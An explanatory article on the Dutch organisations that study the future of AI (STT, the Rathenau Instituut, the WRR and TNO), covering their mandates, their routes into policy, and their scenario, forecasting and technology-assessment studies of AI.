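# STT, the Rathenau Instituut, the WRR and Dutch government AI strategy: who studies the future of AI in the Netherlands, and how

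## The Dutch bodies that study the future of AI, and whom they serve

Several organisations in the Netherlands study how artificial intelligence (AI) may develop and affect society. Stichting Toekomstbeeld der Techniek (STT), in English the Netherlands Study Centre for Technology Trends, is an independent foundation that describes possible futures decades ahead. The Rathenau Instituut is a public institute that researches the social, ethical and legal effects of technology. The Scientific Council for Government Policy (Wetenschappelijke Raad voor het Regeringsbeleid, WRR) advises the government on long-term questions. TNO, the country's large public organisation for applied research, builds technology and studies where it is heading. None of them makes policy; the cabinet sets the national AI strategy and answers for it to both houses of parliament, the House of Representatives (Tweede Kamer)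 and the Senate (Eerste Kamer).

All of these bodies are older than the present interest in AI, and each took up the subject as part of a task it already had. As a result, their reports often cover different questions about the same technology, which makes them hard to compare.

### Scenario, forecast, technology assessment, advice

An invented example helps here. Suppose that Dutch municipalities start using AI to draft decisions on applications for social assistance.

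A scenario describes one possible future in detail, without claiming that it will happen. Writers usually produce several. One might be set in 2050 in a town where applicants never meet an official and payments adjust automatically every month, and another in a town whose residents voted to stop using the software after a series of wrongful refusals. Neither is assigned a probability, and later events cannot refute either. Scenarios are useful if they reveal a choice that people had overlooked. Scenario writing is part of foresight, the structured study of several possible futures to inform present choices.

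A forecast is an estimate of what will happen and when, such as a 60 percent chance that at least half of all municipalities will let AI write first drafts by the end of 2030. In January 2031, someone can count how many do. A forecaster who makes enough of these estimates builds up a good or bad track record.

Technology assessment focuses more on the software itself. Researchers would find out whether a rejected applicant can learn why, whether errors affect people with irregular incomes more often, and who is liable for those errors. They judge the software by public values, the goods that society expects the state to protect for everyone, such as privacy, autonomy, equal treatment and human dignity. They do this work for politicians and for public debate.

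Policy advice ends in a recommendation to someone who can act on it, for instance that the minister should require a named official to sign every refusal and should pay for the training. The Dutch framework law on advisory bodies, the *Kaderwet adviescolleges* (Staatsblad, 1996), defines such a body more narrowly, as one with a public-law task of advising the government on binding rules or national policy.

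The categories overlap. The *Evaluation of the Rathenau Instituut 2012-2016* (2017), by an outside committee, praised the institute for balanced studies that refrain from recommendations. Yet five years earlier, TAB-Brief's *Das niederländische Rathenau Instituut* (2012), a profile in the newsletter of the German parliament's technology assessment office, listed two-page briefs with recommendations for action among the institute's products. STT defines its role more strictly. According to Stichting Toekomstbeeld der Techniek's annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026), it makes no predictions and describes alternative pictures of the future. Whether an STT scenario came true is therefore the wrong test of its quality.

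### The bodies and their tasks

The Royal Netherlands Society of Engineers (KIVI) founded STT on 29 February 1968. STT is a private foundation funded by contributions from companies, research institutes, civil-society organisations and government. About 60 organisations support it with money and expertise, and each may send two people to its advisory council, which had more than 100 members in 2025. The foundation's board members come from this council. STT looks 20 years ahead and further, though the horizon on its English profile page is still "10 years and beyond". It has no single client, and its reports are for its partners and any other interested readers. For the general public, it also runs a free course on thinking about the future and an online voting aid on technology.

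The Rathenau Instituut began in 1986, when the education minister set up the Netherlands Organisation for Technology Assessment (NOTA). It was renamed in 1994 after the chair of an advisory group on microelectronics that had pointed to the importance of technology assessment in 1980. The institute is governed by a ministerial decree, which the education ministry (OCW) revised in its *Instellingbesluit Rathenau Instituut* (2009). Under the decree, its task is to contribute to public debate and political judgement on science and technology, in particular in both Houses of the Dutch parliament and in the European Parliament. Its second task is to study how the Dutch science system works, and this research is explicitly meant for the cabinet as well. In its notes to the decree, the ministry classed the institute as separate from the advisory councils, the planning bureaus and the ordinary institutes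 for policy research.

The WRR started in provisional form in 1972, and Parliament gave it a permanent basis in the *Instellingswet W.R.R* (Staatsblad, 1976). Its job is to give the government scientifically grounded information on developments that may affect society in the longer term, to point out contradictions and likely bottlenecks in time, and to set out policy alternatives. The law doesn't define the longer term in years. The WRR may also propose remedies for structural gaps in Dutch futures research, inside and outside government, and for poor coordination among those who do it. It has between five and eleven members. The chair works full time and the others work at least two days a week. By law the WRR advises the government, but *Opgave AI* (Prins, Sheikh and colleagues, 2021), its report on AI, describes it as an adviser to parliament too.

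TNO has existed since 1932 and has its own act of parliament. It works for ministries and companies, with both state funding and contract income, so how far ahead it looks depends on the client's question. The three planning bureaus are government institutes that analyse policy independently: the CPB for the economy, the PBL for the environment and the SCP for social and cultural life. The CPB's regular economic projections are the closest thing the Dutch state has to an official forecast.

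| Body | Start | Legal basis | Who pays | Whom it serves | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STT | 1968 | Private foundation | About 60 partners, ministries among them | Partners and the public | 20 years and beyond |
| Rathenau Instituut | 1986, as NOTA | Ministerial decree | The state, through the science academy KNAW | Both Houses, European Parliament, cabinet, public | Not fixed; two-year work programmes |
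| WRR | 1972 | Own law since 1976 | The state | The government, through the prime minister | "Longer term", no number of years |
| TNO | 1932 | Own law | The state and paying clients | Ministries and companies | Depends on the project |
| CPB, PBL, SCP | 1945, 2008, 1973 | Institutes within ministries | The state | Cabinet, parliament, public | From next year to several decades |

Two advisory councils also touch on AI. In the Social and Economic Council (SER), employers, unions and independent experts advise on economic and social policy. The *Wet Adviesraad voor wetenschap, technologie en innovatie* (Staatsblad, 2014) gave the council for science, technology and innovation (AWTI) its legal basis. In July 2026, the cabinet created an independent productivity council under Pauline van der Meer Mohr, with AI among its subjects (Nieuws.nl, *Nieuwe Productiviteitsraad moet economie productiever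 maken*, 2026).

### From report to policy

Who may request a study depends on the body. A minister or either House of parliament can send a written request to an advisory council under the framework law. The council may also advise the minister without being asked if it first tells the minister and both Houses that it plans to. The minister sets the council's yearly work programme.

The government found that last rule unsuitable for the WRR. In the Tweede Kamer's *Memorie van toelichting* (1997), the explanatory memorandum to a change in the WRR's law, ministers argued that the Council has a broader task than other advisory bodies and is more like a planning bureau. They added that it must be free to publish reports that do not suit the government. Parliament agreed, and since the Staatsblad's *Wet van 11 december 1997 tot wijziging van de Instellingswet W.R.R* (1998), the WRR has formally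 been outside the framework law and has set its own programme after consulting the prime minister, who must first hear the cabinet. The cabinet can still put questions to the WRR, and *Opgave AI* responds to one about AI and public values.

The Rathenau Instituut's board adopts a work programme every two years, after talks with the minister, the WRR and the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences (KNAW). The minister then sends the programme to parliament with a position on it. STT's network guides its choice of topics. For 2026, STT planned at least two short projects on questions that groups of partner organisations would bring.

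The reports reach parliament in different ways. A WRR report goes to the prime minister, and the Council publishes it once the cabinet has taken note of it. An advisory council sends its advice to whoever asked for it, and sends the minister a copy if the request came from one of the Houses. Researchers at the Rathenau Instituut deal directly with members of parliament at hearings, expert meetings and background talks. STT has no formal channel and has to find a willing politician. In September 2025 it handed a scenario study on knowledge security to Barbara Kathmann, a member of the House's committee on digital affairs.

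The cabinet answers official advice with a cabinet response (*kabinetsreactie*), a letter to parliament in which ministers say what they will do with the advice. Article 24 of the framework law requires a minister to inform both Houses of his position within three months. This applies to advice that he requested and received on time, and to unsolicited advice on the main lines of policy. If he misses the deadline, he must explain why. He may reject every recommendation, and accepting one does not by itself produce a budget or a bill.

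In 2012 the government proposed to scrap even this modest duty, arguing that the responses added too little to political debate and that ministers would do better to take up advice when the subject came onto the agenda. The Council of State (Raad van State, 2013), which advises on legislation, objected that publication alone does not make advice fully usable in debate, because members of parliament also need to know where the cabinet stands. It added that a cabinet response can itself put a subject on the agenda, and that without one the right moment to take up the advice might never come.

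That is the better argument in principle, but the practice it defended was not impressive. The minister who first announced the plan had told the Tweede Kamer that cabinets mostly missed the three-month deadline, and that the advisory bodies in particular found the quality of the responses inadequate. The Council of State itself cited a 2004 study by Tilburg University and the consultancy Berenschot, whose researchers often found letters that did little more than express thanks and promise to get to work. They still saw some use in such letters, because writing one forces a ministry to read the advice. They also found that meeting the deadline was a poor guide to a report's eventual influence. Long waits still occur. An advisory committee on whether a member of parliament may also sit in the cabinet reported in June 2024, and the Kabinet (2025) replied almost eleven months later.

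The WRR has a separate arrangement, older than the framework law. The prime minister must inform the WRR of the cabinet's findings on each report, and the WRR can ask the cabinet for a hearing on them. The provision sets no deadline and does not mention parliament, so on paper the cabinet owes its answer to the WRR. The covering letter to *Opgave AI* accordingly ends with a polite reminder to the prime minister that the WRR looks forward to the cabinet's findings.

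Neither the Rathenau Instituut, under its decree, nor STT, as a private foundation, is entitled to a reply to its reports, but members of parliament can ask for one. The House wrote to the education minister on 24 June 2025 about a Rathenau report on Dutch research spending and performance, and ten days later it received Rijksoverheid's *Reactie op het rapport 'Nederlands onderzoek en ontwikkeling in internationaal perspectief'* (2025). The bodies' work can also have influence through the media. TAB-Brief credited a Rathenau documentary, *Baby for Sale*, with prompting the cabinet to work out an official position on its subject.

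### Who pays and who appoints

All of these bodies call themselves independent, and the word covers rather different arrangements.

The WRR is close to the government but independent in what it writes. The state funds it. The prime minister nominates its members with the cabinet's agreement, and the Crown appoints them for five years, with one immediate reappointment possible. Having its own work programme and making its reports public help protect its independence. According to Rijksoverheid's *Benoeming nieuwe voorzitter WRR* (2026), the cabinet agreed in October 2026, on the prime minister's proposal, to make Dirk Schoenmaker chair from 1 February 2027. Schoenmaker is a professor of finance at Erasmus University Rotterdam who works on sustainable finance, central banks and European integration. He succeeds Corien Prins, the first-named author of *Opgave AI*, who leaves in January after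 ten years.

The Rathenau Instituut has to maintain its independence from both the education minister and KNAW. The minister appoints the board, but since 2009 only on the board's own nomination and after consulting KNAW and the WRR. The minister can comment on the work programme, and the board must report each year on what it did with the comments, but the decree gives the minister no veto. KNAW passes on the state's money, employs the staff and must approve the budget, but it also guarantees the institute's freedom over the content of its work. If KNAW and the institute disagree about that freedom, the minister can appoint a mediator whose decision binds both.

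The 2017 evaluators saw no interference with content, but they found that KNAW no longer wanted legal responsibility for an institute that does no basic research. They advised turning the institute into a separate foundation. The minister at the time, Ingrid van Engelshoven, promised to examine with both parties whether that was necessary.

Ministers appoint no one at STT (Stichting Toekomstbeeld der Techniek), but its funders sit on the council that supplies its board. In 2025 those funders included six ministries, the tax authority, TNO, KNAW, the network company Cisco and the consultancy Capgemini. STT has some 60 contributors, so no single one has an obvious hold over the outcome, which is a real safeguard. But relying on contributors makes STT less secure than the WRR, which is established by law. STT reported that commercial partners were leaving as Dutch firms became more international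 and found membership harder to justify, and its director wrote that the foundation would have to keep proving its right to exist.

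## How STT and TNO look ahead: scenarios and forecasts

STT's main work on AI is a three-part study from 2019 and 2020 by Rudy van Belkom, then a researcher there and now the director. He asked how AI will change decision-making, since people are leaving more and more decisions to machines. Part I forecasts the technology under the heading "Voorspellen" (predicting), although STT otherwise avoids predictions. Part II contains scenarios, and Part III uses backcasting, which starts from a future people want and works back to the steps that could lead there.

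Maria de Kleijn-Lloyd, then at the publisher Elsevier, chaired a think tank of twelve people that advised on the study. Its members included civil servants, professors, the chief executive of Capgemini and a scientist from TNO.

### Part I: when machines might match people

Van Belkom's *Duikboten zwemmen niet* ("Submarines don't swim") draws on the literature and interviews with 40 experts, including AI researchers, psychologists and public administration specialists. The title reflects his view that computers need not think like people, just as submarines do not swim like fish and aeroplanes do not fly like birds. He would leave complex statistics to computers and socially sensitive questions to humans.

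Most experts nonetheless expected general AI, a system that can do every intellectual task a person can, but they disagreed about when it would arrive. Van Belkom cited the futurist Martin Ford, who asked 18 leading researchers for a date in 2018. Their answers ranged from 2029 (the futurist Ray Kurzweil) to 2200 (the roboticist Rodney Brooks), and the average was 81 years away. Most of the others would give a date only anonymously, and some refused to give one. Estimates in larger surveys clustered around 20 to 40 years away. Van Belkom also cited Oxford research from 2014 on 96 dated predictions made between 1950 and 2012. More than a third of them put general AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, so the expected date kept receding.

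Van Belkom wrote that machines using existing techniques would most likely not come close to human intelligence. They could not apply what they had learned in one field to another, they lacked common sense, and they confused correlation with cause. Google Translate, for example, could translate traffic rules but could not apply them on the road. He expected the breakthrough to come from "deep reasoning", a combination of neural networks, which learn patterns from data, and programs that follow explicit logical rules.

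In late 2026, this forecast seems to have failed on its main point. Developers got most of the way to general AI by enlarging neural networks and training them more, and a single general-purpose model can now explain traffic rules, write software and prove theorems. The combination that van Belkom expected exists only in part, where models use calculators or proof checkers. Whether any of this counts as general AI still depends on the definition, but Kurzweil's forecast of 2029 no longer looks eccentric, and the average of about 2099 looks far too late.

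One of van Belkom's own warnings has held up better. He cited the writer Arthur C. Clarke's survey of past predictions, which found that a few optimists foresaw each breakthrough while a large majority of established experts contradicted them. He asked whether AI would follow the same pattern.

### Part II: five futures in 2035

Patrick van der Duin, STT's director at the time, used the tax authority as an example to explain why Part II turned from forecasts to scenarios. The authority can estimate next year's payments very accurately from its data, but it can't use those data to predict what it will be taxing in 2030.

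*De computer zegt nee* ("Computer says no") presents five scenarios, in rising order of AI's presence. Van Belkom and the think tank reduced the disagreements in Part I to four driving forces: the strategic interests that governments and companies see in AI, the resources available for it (data, computing power, energy, knowledge), its performance compared with people, and society's willingness to let it decide. Van Belkom compared these forces to sliders on a mixing desk, and each scenario is a different combination of settings. Scenario writers often draw two axes instead, such as narrow versus general AI, and develop one scenario for each of the four corners, but he found this too crude for AI.

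| Scenario | Interests | Resources | Performance | Acceptance | What AI becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game Over | Given up | Low | Low | Almost none | A failed promise; funding stops |
| The winner takes all | Very high | Limited | Limited | Low | A tool for people, and a prize that world powers fight over |
| Privacy for sale | Very high | High | High in narrow tasks only | Very high | A replacement for people in many fields |
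| Robot Rights | High | Very high | Equal to people | Limited | A partner with legal rights and duties |
| The Singularity is here | High | Very high | Above people in every field | Very high | The system that runs society |

Thirty experts then worked out the consequences in four workshops, on health care, security, government and work. They came from a rather small circle, with five from TNO and four from STT itself. They wrote stories together from prompts such as the worst and the best that could happen in their field, a technique known as science fiction prototyping. Van Belkom sorted their ideas by scenario and noticed that few fitted Robot Rights. The participants could picture keeping or losing control, but they had little idea what sharing it would look like.

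Each scenario opens with an invented news article dated 16 December 2035. Van Belkom chose the year to suit a horizon of 10 to 20 years, although in Part I he had planned the scenarios for only 5 to 10 years ahead. STT intends such figures to free readers from the concerns of the moment and does not mean them literally.

In the scenario "Privacy for sale", governments and companies in the years before 2035 treat AI as the answer to economic and social problems and automate everything they can. People give away their data without thinking about it. The large technology companies grow stronger, and European rules become impossible to enforce. AI outperforms people at specialised tasks but does not reach general intelligence. People still lose control, because so many narrow systems are linked together that nobody can trace how they reach a decision.

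The effects are mixed. In health care, machines take over routine work, which largely solves the staff shortage and leaves more time for patients. Some patients refuse to be treated by a human doctor. Insurers charge less to customers who share their data. People on low incomes therefore share it, and live healthily to keep their premiums down, while the rich pay extra to keep their data private and their habits unhealthy. In politics, a system turns public values and data on citizens' behaviour into policy. Decisions come closer to what most people want, but the system overlooks minorities for whom it has little data, known in the scenario as "The Unseen". Self-driving cars sharply reduce accidents. Repetitive jobs disappear, and the people who did them lose the appreciation and company they found at work.

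Under "implications", van Belkom looked at what happens when the results of such systems are fed back into them as data. Suppose an algorithm calculates that black men return to prison more often and therefore assigns them longer sentences. Those sentences enter the data and seem to confirm the rule, even though biased policing may already have distorted the figures. If many systems are linked, people could end up in something like a caste, with only the wealthy able to buy their way out. A human who signs off on the final decision may have little real influence on it.

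The scenario ends with three "early warning signals", which are newspaper headlines from 2017 and 2019 about killer robots, computers that outdo doctors, and Chinese authorities barring citizens with too few points from travelling. These signals are the weakest part of the method. All three stories were published before the study, so later readers cannot use them to judge whether this future is getting closer. A more useful signal would be something that has not happened yet, such as the first Dutch health insurer to charge customers more for withholding data.

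The scenarios are more useful as a test of policy. In his closing essay, van Belkom compared them with the cabinet's Strategic Action Plan for AI of October 2019. The urge to automate that he saw in the plan pointed towards "Privacy for sale", while its ambition to make the Netherlands a front-runner suggested a race, as in "The winner takes all". He complained that the cabinet counted on one line of development and had given too little thought to the others.

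### Part III: which future people want

Van Belkom planned round-table talks on ethics for the last part. An earlier plan for a Delphi study, in which experts answer several rounds of questions, had been dropped by Part II.

In her foreword to STT's *AI no longer has a plug* (2020), de Kleijn-Lloyd argued that people easily agree on principles such as privacy and fairness but find them hard to apply. One developer might call an algorithm transparent after publishing all its code, sometimes terabytes that only a few experts can follow. Another might publish a plain account of the main design choices, the data and the side effects. Principles such as transparency and privacy can also conflict, and someone then has to decide which comes first.

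She was writing in April 2020, just after the health ministry held a public "appathon" for a coronavirus app. "Accurate" could mean that the app misses no infections or that it sends nobody into quarantine needlessly. She wrote that designers already make such choices every day, and she wanted the public to have a say in them.

### Questions for parliament: De Toekomst Kamer

STT has since tried to bring its scenarios closer to politics. De Toekomst Kamer ("the Future Chamber", a play on Tweede Kamer) is a think tank of more than 50 organisations from STT's network. According to *Impactprogramma 2025-2026* (van Belkom, 2024), its members work out the long-term consequences of a policy choice and offer the result, unasked and free of charge, to the relevant committee of the Tweede Kamer. They ask questions rather than give advice, in the hope that members of parliament will put those questions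 to the cabinet.

Its first publication, in 2024, was about the algorithm register, the public list in which Dutch government bodies describe the algorithms they use. The WRR also recommends this register. De Toekomst Kamer gave the committee on digital affairs several scenarios for it. Barbara Kathmann, who chaired the committee, welcomed them because members could now ask the minister which scenario the current policy was based on. Van Belkom had asked the same question about the 2019 action plan. Alexandra van Huffelen, the state secretary for digital affairs, responded at length in a letter on digital policy in June 2024.

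That was a good result for a private foundation with no right to a reply. It shows that the scenarios got attention, but not that they led to a change in the register.

The rule against advice is also less strict than it sounds, because choosing the scenarios already steers the debate. In the foreword to the same programme, STT did give advice. The previous cabinet had wanted a Rapid Response Team for AI, a group of ICT experts to react quickly to new developments. Van Belkom thought that even a rapid response would come too late. He pointed out that scientists were working on an "Answer Machine" as early as 1964, so society had had 60 years to think about something like ChatGPT. He called for an early warning team with the power to stop harmful applications in advance, and believed such a team would have blocked the government's fraud detection system.

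That example supports testing systems before use, which is a narrower proposal than the one he made. Officials could have found the faults in a fraud detection system this way without predicting the distant future. A team that blocks technologies because of what they may do in 20 years would need foreknowledge that STT says nobody has.

### TNO's forecast of fourteen technologies

TNO works with estimates in years. Marianne Schoenmakers and her colleagues at TNO Vector wrote *Zicht op de digitale toekomst* ("A view on the digital future") for a ministry. It was meant to help the government decide in time whether to regulate, stimulate or otherwise shape a new technology. At the ministry's request, the researchers also looked at effects on minors.

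From the literature and consultations with experts they chose fourteen digital technologies:

- agentic AI, AI-driven robots and deepfakes;
- quantum algorithms, quantum-safe cryptography, and neuromorphic computing, which imitates the structure of the brain;
- digital twins (virtual copies of physical things or processes), spatial computing, which blends digital content with physical space, and 6G;
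- multiparty computing, with which organisations can do calculations on each other's data without seeing them, digital wallets and cryptocurrency;
- bioinformatics and neurological enhancement.

Sixty-four TNO experts then estimated in a survey how many years each technology would take to become mainstream (to spread beyond the early users). The researchers plotted the weighted average. The experts also ticked which of fifteen areas of society they expected each technology to affect considerably, and an area counted if at least half of them ticked it. The researchers calculated a third measure, "momentum", by adding up investments, patents, publications and search trends.

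The experts expected agentic AI to affect nine of the fifteen areas, more than any other technology. The term refers to systems that plan and carry out complex tasks with little human supervision. The nine areas included defence, education and digital infrastructure. Digital twins came second, with seven areas. The experts also expected agentic AI to be among the first technologies to become mainstream, along with deepfakes, digital twins and bioinformatics.

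The momentum scores fit this poorly. Digital twins, 6G, spatial computing and multiparty computing stood out, but agentic AI did not, even though companies were investing enormous sums in AI. This is probably because patents and publications take years to build up under a new name, which would make the scores least reliable for the fastest-moving technologies.

The second half of *Zicht op de digitale toekomst* deals with public values. Policy experts selected agentic AI and AI-driven robots for closer study, but not digital twins. Workshop participants discussed two uses of agentic AI. A virtual friend is always available and does not judge, but it collects intimate data and may weaken social skills. A system that the tax authority uses to help people avoid debt could make the authority's services more accessible, but it may work less well for minorities. In both cases, the participants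 worried about manipulation and dependence on foreign technology companies. They concluded that the effects depend heavily on the application and on who develops and owns it.

AI-driven robots combine a machine body with software that can interpret images and speech. The researchers thought large-scale use was still a long way off, but they expected robots to appear in more and more places, possibly including shops, hospitals and the police. Of the 64 experts, 49 agreed that technologies can have more impact when combined, and one expected agents and robots together to do far more than either does now.

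The forecasters were right to put agentic AI first, but they underestimated how fast it would develop. They described the agents of the time as mostly following a fixed workflow, and they listed building and deploying software among the future uses. By December 2026, agents build and deploy software every day.

STT's nearest equivalent is its Horizonscan 2055, launched in April 2026 after organisations in its network kept asking which technologies to watch. The scan covers emerging technologies in general and differs from TNO's work in whom STT consults. Van Belkom's plan is for people from different parts of society to say which problems matter to them, what uses they see for a technology and how it could harm them, whereas TNO put its questions about impact to its own staff.

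### Can anyone check the results?

Events can prove a TNO estimate wrong, but the test is less precise than it appears. The researchers set no threshold for "mainstream", such as a share of households or companies, so two people could look at the same figures in 2030 and disagree about whether the forecast came true. All 64 respondents work for one organisation and may share its blind spots. The survey also covers only fourteen chosen technologies, so it provides no warning about any others.

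Repeating the survey would help. TNO Vector's *Mapping the digital future of the Netherlands* (2026) calls for a permanent technology monitor to keep policymakers informed. Such a monitor would also build up a record of estimates that others could later compare with events.

Scenarios cannot build up such a record, and their main risk is leaving out the one that matters. STT's four drivers would give sixteen combinations even if each had only two settings, and van Belkom worked out five. None of the five describes a highly capable general AI that stays under the control of a few companies or states. In "Privacy for sale" the companies are powerful but their AI is narrow, and in "The Singularity is here" companies and governments have both lost control. Much of the argument about AI in 2026 concerns the case between these two. Kathmann's question and one ministerial reply are the only evidence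 so far on whether STT's scenarios have changed anyone's decisions.

### What STT can and cannot take on

STT does all this with a small staff. In December 2024, van Belkom listed a director, an office manager, a part-time knowledge coordinator and three researchers, each of whom spends up to a year and a half on one study. The economic affairs ministry had granted €163,000 a year for five years from 2020, and the education ministry was paying €267,000 a year. STT also receives contributions from its partners. If a researcher fell ill, their study stopped completely, so STT planned to bring in more outside researchers, postdocs and interns.

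STT also divides its attention between AI and other subjects. It admitted in 2025 that technology had slipped into the background of its work. Two of the three studies under way in its programme for 2025 and 2026 were about the future of water and the future of human contact. STT also deliberately did not name technology as a theme of its free public course.

Yet the same programme also planned to examine, in 2025 and 2026, whether the country needed a planning bureau for technology, how to set one up and whether STT itself could fill the role. Van Belkom argued that the three existing planning bureaus leave out the influence of technology on society. A new bureau could help them interpret new technology and could comment on policy papers such as the National Technology Strategy. The gap may well be real, but three researchers could not fill it, and STT would first have to become a rather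 different organisation. As of December 2026, the Netherlands still has no planning bureau for technology.

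## How the Rathenau Instituut assesses AI against public values

The Rathenau Instituut usually looks less far ahead than STT. Its researchers ask whether a new technology threatens public values and whether anyone has the power to step in. *Urgent Upgrade* (Kool, Timmer and colleagues, 2017) applied this method to digitisation as a whole, with AI as one of eight technologies.

### The Senate's question

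On 23 September 2014, Senator Arda Gerkens and five colleagues introduced a motion about the Internet of Things, the network of everyday objects that exchange data online. They called its spread unstoppable and expected social, legal and psychological effects as well as technical ones. They wanted the government to ask the Rathenau Instituut whether the Netherlands needed a committee to advise on the ethics of digitisation. The interior ministry passed on the request at the end of 2015, and the institute published its answer in February 2017.

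The researchers asked which technologies were driving digitisation and would keep driving it over the next five to ten years, which social and ethical problems these technologies raised, and whether Dutch institutions were dealing with those problems. Their supervisory committee included Corien Prins, who later joined the WRR.

### From technologies to values

The eight technologies were robotics, the Internet of Things, biometrics (recognising people by physical features), persuasive technology (products that aim to change behaviour), digital platforms, virtual and augmented reality, big data and algorithms, and AI. The team searched scientific literature, mostly from 2010 onwards, for the name of each technology combined with words such as "ethics" and "moral". The same problems kept coming up, and the team sorted them under seven headings.

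| Heading | Some of the problems under it |
|---|---|
| Privacy | Surveillance; use of data for a new purpose; intrusion on thoughts and feelings |
| Autonomy | Manipulation; paternalism; less freedom of choice |
| Safety and security | Poor information security; identity fraud; physical danger |
| Control over technology | Opaque algorithms; unpredictable behaviour; unclear responsibility |
| Human dignity | Dehumanisation; loss of skills and social contact; unemployment |
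| Equity and equality | Discrimination; exclusion; stigma |
| Balances of power | Unfair competition; exploitation; shifting relations between companies, consumers and government |

They also noticed that many of the technologies shared a pattern, which they called a cybernetic feedback loop. A device measures something in the physical world, software analyses the data, and the result immediately changes the service. In a smart home, for example, a thermostat learns when the residents want heat. The loop can go wrong in policing if software sends extra officers to a neighbourhood, because they record more offences there and the software then predicts more crime in the same place. Van Belkom later described a similar loop for prison sentences in his scenarios at STT.

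In the last step, the team examined who was protecting each value. It looked at researchers, human rights bodies, civil society organisations, regulators, ministries and politicians, and noted which issues each group was raising and what the group was doing about them.

### A care robot, step by step

A robot that helps an older person at home is an example of how these steps work together. Its sensors record how the resident moves and feels, and it may send the data to a server for analysis.

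The researchers found several problems with this in the literature. Two fall under privacy: the robot can watch someone around the clock, including when that person is undressed or about to take a bath, and a resident with dementia may not know that it is recording. If the robot replaces visits by care workers, the resident may lose human contact and the workers may lose skills, which the researchers classed under human dignity. If the robot does something unexpected, someone has to answer for it, which falls under control over technology. Kool and colleagues thought the most urgent question was which tasks people want to leave to robots, and what minimum of human involvement humane care requires.

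The results of the institutional check then varied widely between values. Rules on personal data already existed, European lawmakers were tightening them, and regulators were getting more powers. For human dignity, autonomy and responsibility, the researchers found that proper arrangements did not yet exist. A regulator could therefore act on what the robot recorded, but it was much less clear who should decide how much human contact a patient should keep.

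Including the institutions is the most useful part of the method. Lists of ethical worries about robots were easy to find in 2017, but this addition let the researchers tell senators whether an institution was already responsible for each worry.

### Why the institute advised against a committee

The researchers found five blind spots across all eight technologies. Ministries coordinated too little and were slow to turn ethical problems into policy. Fundamental rights needed better protection in the digital society. Regulators were too weak and consulted each other too little. Companies developing digital products needed to take on new responsibilities. Citizens and civil society organisations could not offer enough of a counterweight.

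The senators' concerns were therefore justified, but the institute did not recommend the committee they had in mind. A committee could not close five gaps that so many different parties were responsible for closing. Ministers and companies might also leave difficult questions to it and wait. The researchers added that in their study they had already done much of the groundwork for such a committee.

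The second argument is convincing, since the cabinet's slow and often thin responses to official advice show how easily a question can stall. The third is more awkward, because the government had asked an institute that studies the ethics of technology whether to set up another body for the same subject, and the institute answered partly that it had done the work.

Instead of a committee, Kool and colleagues proposed five actions:

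- a working group across ministries to develop a government-wide vision and coordinate policy;
- stronger regulators;
- a "Digitisation Agreement" in which companies, government and civil society would set out their responsibilities;
- a national debate on digitisation and public values;
- regular debates in both Houses of parliament.

### What had changed by mid-2018

The institute soon followed up with *Directed digitalisation* (Kool, Dujso and van Est, 2018), which reviewed what government, companies and civil society had done between January 2017 and June 2018.

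Progress was clearest on regulators, some of which had received new powers or larger budgets. On privacy and security, the government had moved from making policy to carrying it out. The institute had also held two working conferences with the Social and Economic Council (SER), where companies, regulators and consumer groups discussed what to do. In June 2018, the cabinet published a National Digitalisation Strategy that included plans to strengthen oversight.

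The government had made less progress on the first recommendation and still had no integrated vision. Politicians were now discussing how to make algorithms understandable, protect democracy and keep the data economy fair, but had not yet turned these discussions into policy. They had hardly discussed facial recognition, virtual reality or the effects of digital technology on health.

Kool and colleagues concluded that many parties had begun to act on the first study's message. The institute was judging the effect of its own work, and it is hard to establish that the study caused these actions just because they came after it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which began to apply in May 2018, would have strengthened privacy oversight anyway. The study's influence is more plausible for subjects such as algorithms, where no comparable European law was about to take effect.

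In its 2018 recommendations, the Rathenau Instituut also began to argue that public values should be the starting point of innovation instead of a check at the end. It asked companies to anticipate harm from their own products, and the government to help citizens understand technology and take part in decisions about it. It also repeated its calls for an overall plan and strong regulators.

### Two new human rights

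The institute raised the same concerns with a European audience in *Human rights in the robot age* (May 2017), by Rinie van Est and Joost Gerritsen. The report was requested by a committee of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, whose members come from national parliaments. It proposed two new rights. A right not to be measured, analysed or coached would allow people to stay out of the feedback loop altogether, and a right to meaningful human contact would cover the patient with the care robot.

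The first right would be easier to enforce, because a court can establish whether a company measured someone. "Meaningful" contact is much harder to define, and a care home with too few staff could not provide it even if a treaty required it.

*Algoritmes afwegen* ("Weighing algorithms"), a later study by the institute, examines which measures could protect human rights when public agencies use algorithms to profile citizens.

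### Three futures for AI in science

The institute's most recent large study of AI looks much further ahead. It covers generative AI in science, meaning systems that produce text, images, code or even protein structures on request. *AI and Science*, an entry in the project list of EPTA, the European network of parliamentary technology assessment bodies, describes the study as a foresight project that ran from June 2025 to October 2026.

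The researchers used backcasting, as van Belkom had planned to do at STT. The Rathenau Instituut's discussion paper *Beleidsinterventies voor wenselijke inzet van GenAI in het wetenschapssysteem van de toekomst* (2026) explains the design. The team interviewed experts, analysed documents and attended meetings elsewhere. From this material, they developed three desirable futures for Dutch science in 2040, which stakeholders tested and sharpened at a workshop on 1 December 2025. On 31 March 2026, about 25 experts met at three tables, one for each future, to work out which policies would lead there. The Rathenau Instituut's *Verslag dialoogbijeenkomst* (2026) records what they wanted.

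| Future | Leading values | Use of AI in 2040 | What the experts at the table asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating science | Renewal and speed | Each researcher directs a "research twin" that learns from their own work and the literature | Funding for data and models instead of people and projects; new jobs such as data curator |
| Shared science | Openness and inclusion | AI lowers language barriers, and citizens take part in research as equals | Money for citizen science; AI lessons for researchers and citizens; more varied careers |
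| Craft science | Care and independence | Researchers use AI selectively, with models they can explain and check | Strict codes of conduct; a maximum number of publications per researcher; more money for science |

These are three different ideas of what science is for. In the Rathenau Instituut's full descriptions (2026), progress in accelerating science no longer always requires a complete theoretical explanation, and the traditional research paper has disappeared. One channel carries data for AI systems, and another carries interpretation for people. In craft science, researchers keep looking for causes even when a prediction already works, and they accept delays for the sake of quality, including in medical research. Universities have their own workshops for AI tools, much as instrument makers once built telescopes alongside astronomers.

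The experts disagreed about whether a country can have all three. Some wanted to combine the speed of the first with the precision of the third, and pointed out that transparency mattered at every table. Others thought this would obscure a real choice. They said that shared science leaves no room for fundamental research as it exists today and hardly distinguishes between professional and citizen researchers. The futures also conflict over money, because the first requires spending on data and more powerful models, while under craft science the same money would go to staff and training. The experts also disagreed about whether one set of rules could suit both cell biologists and philosophers of science.

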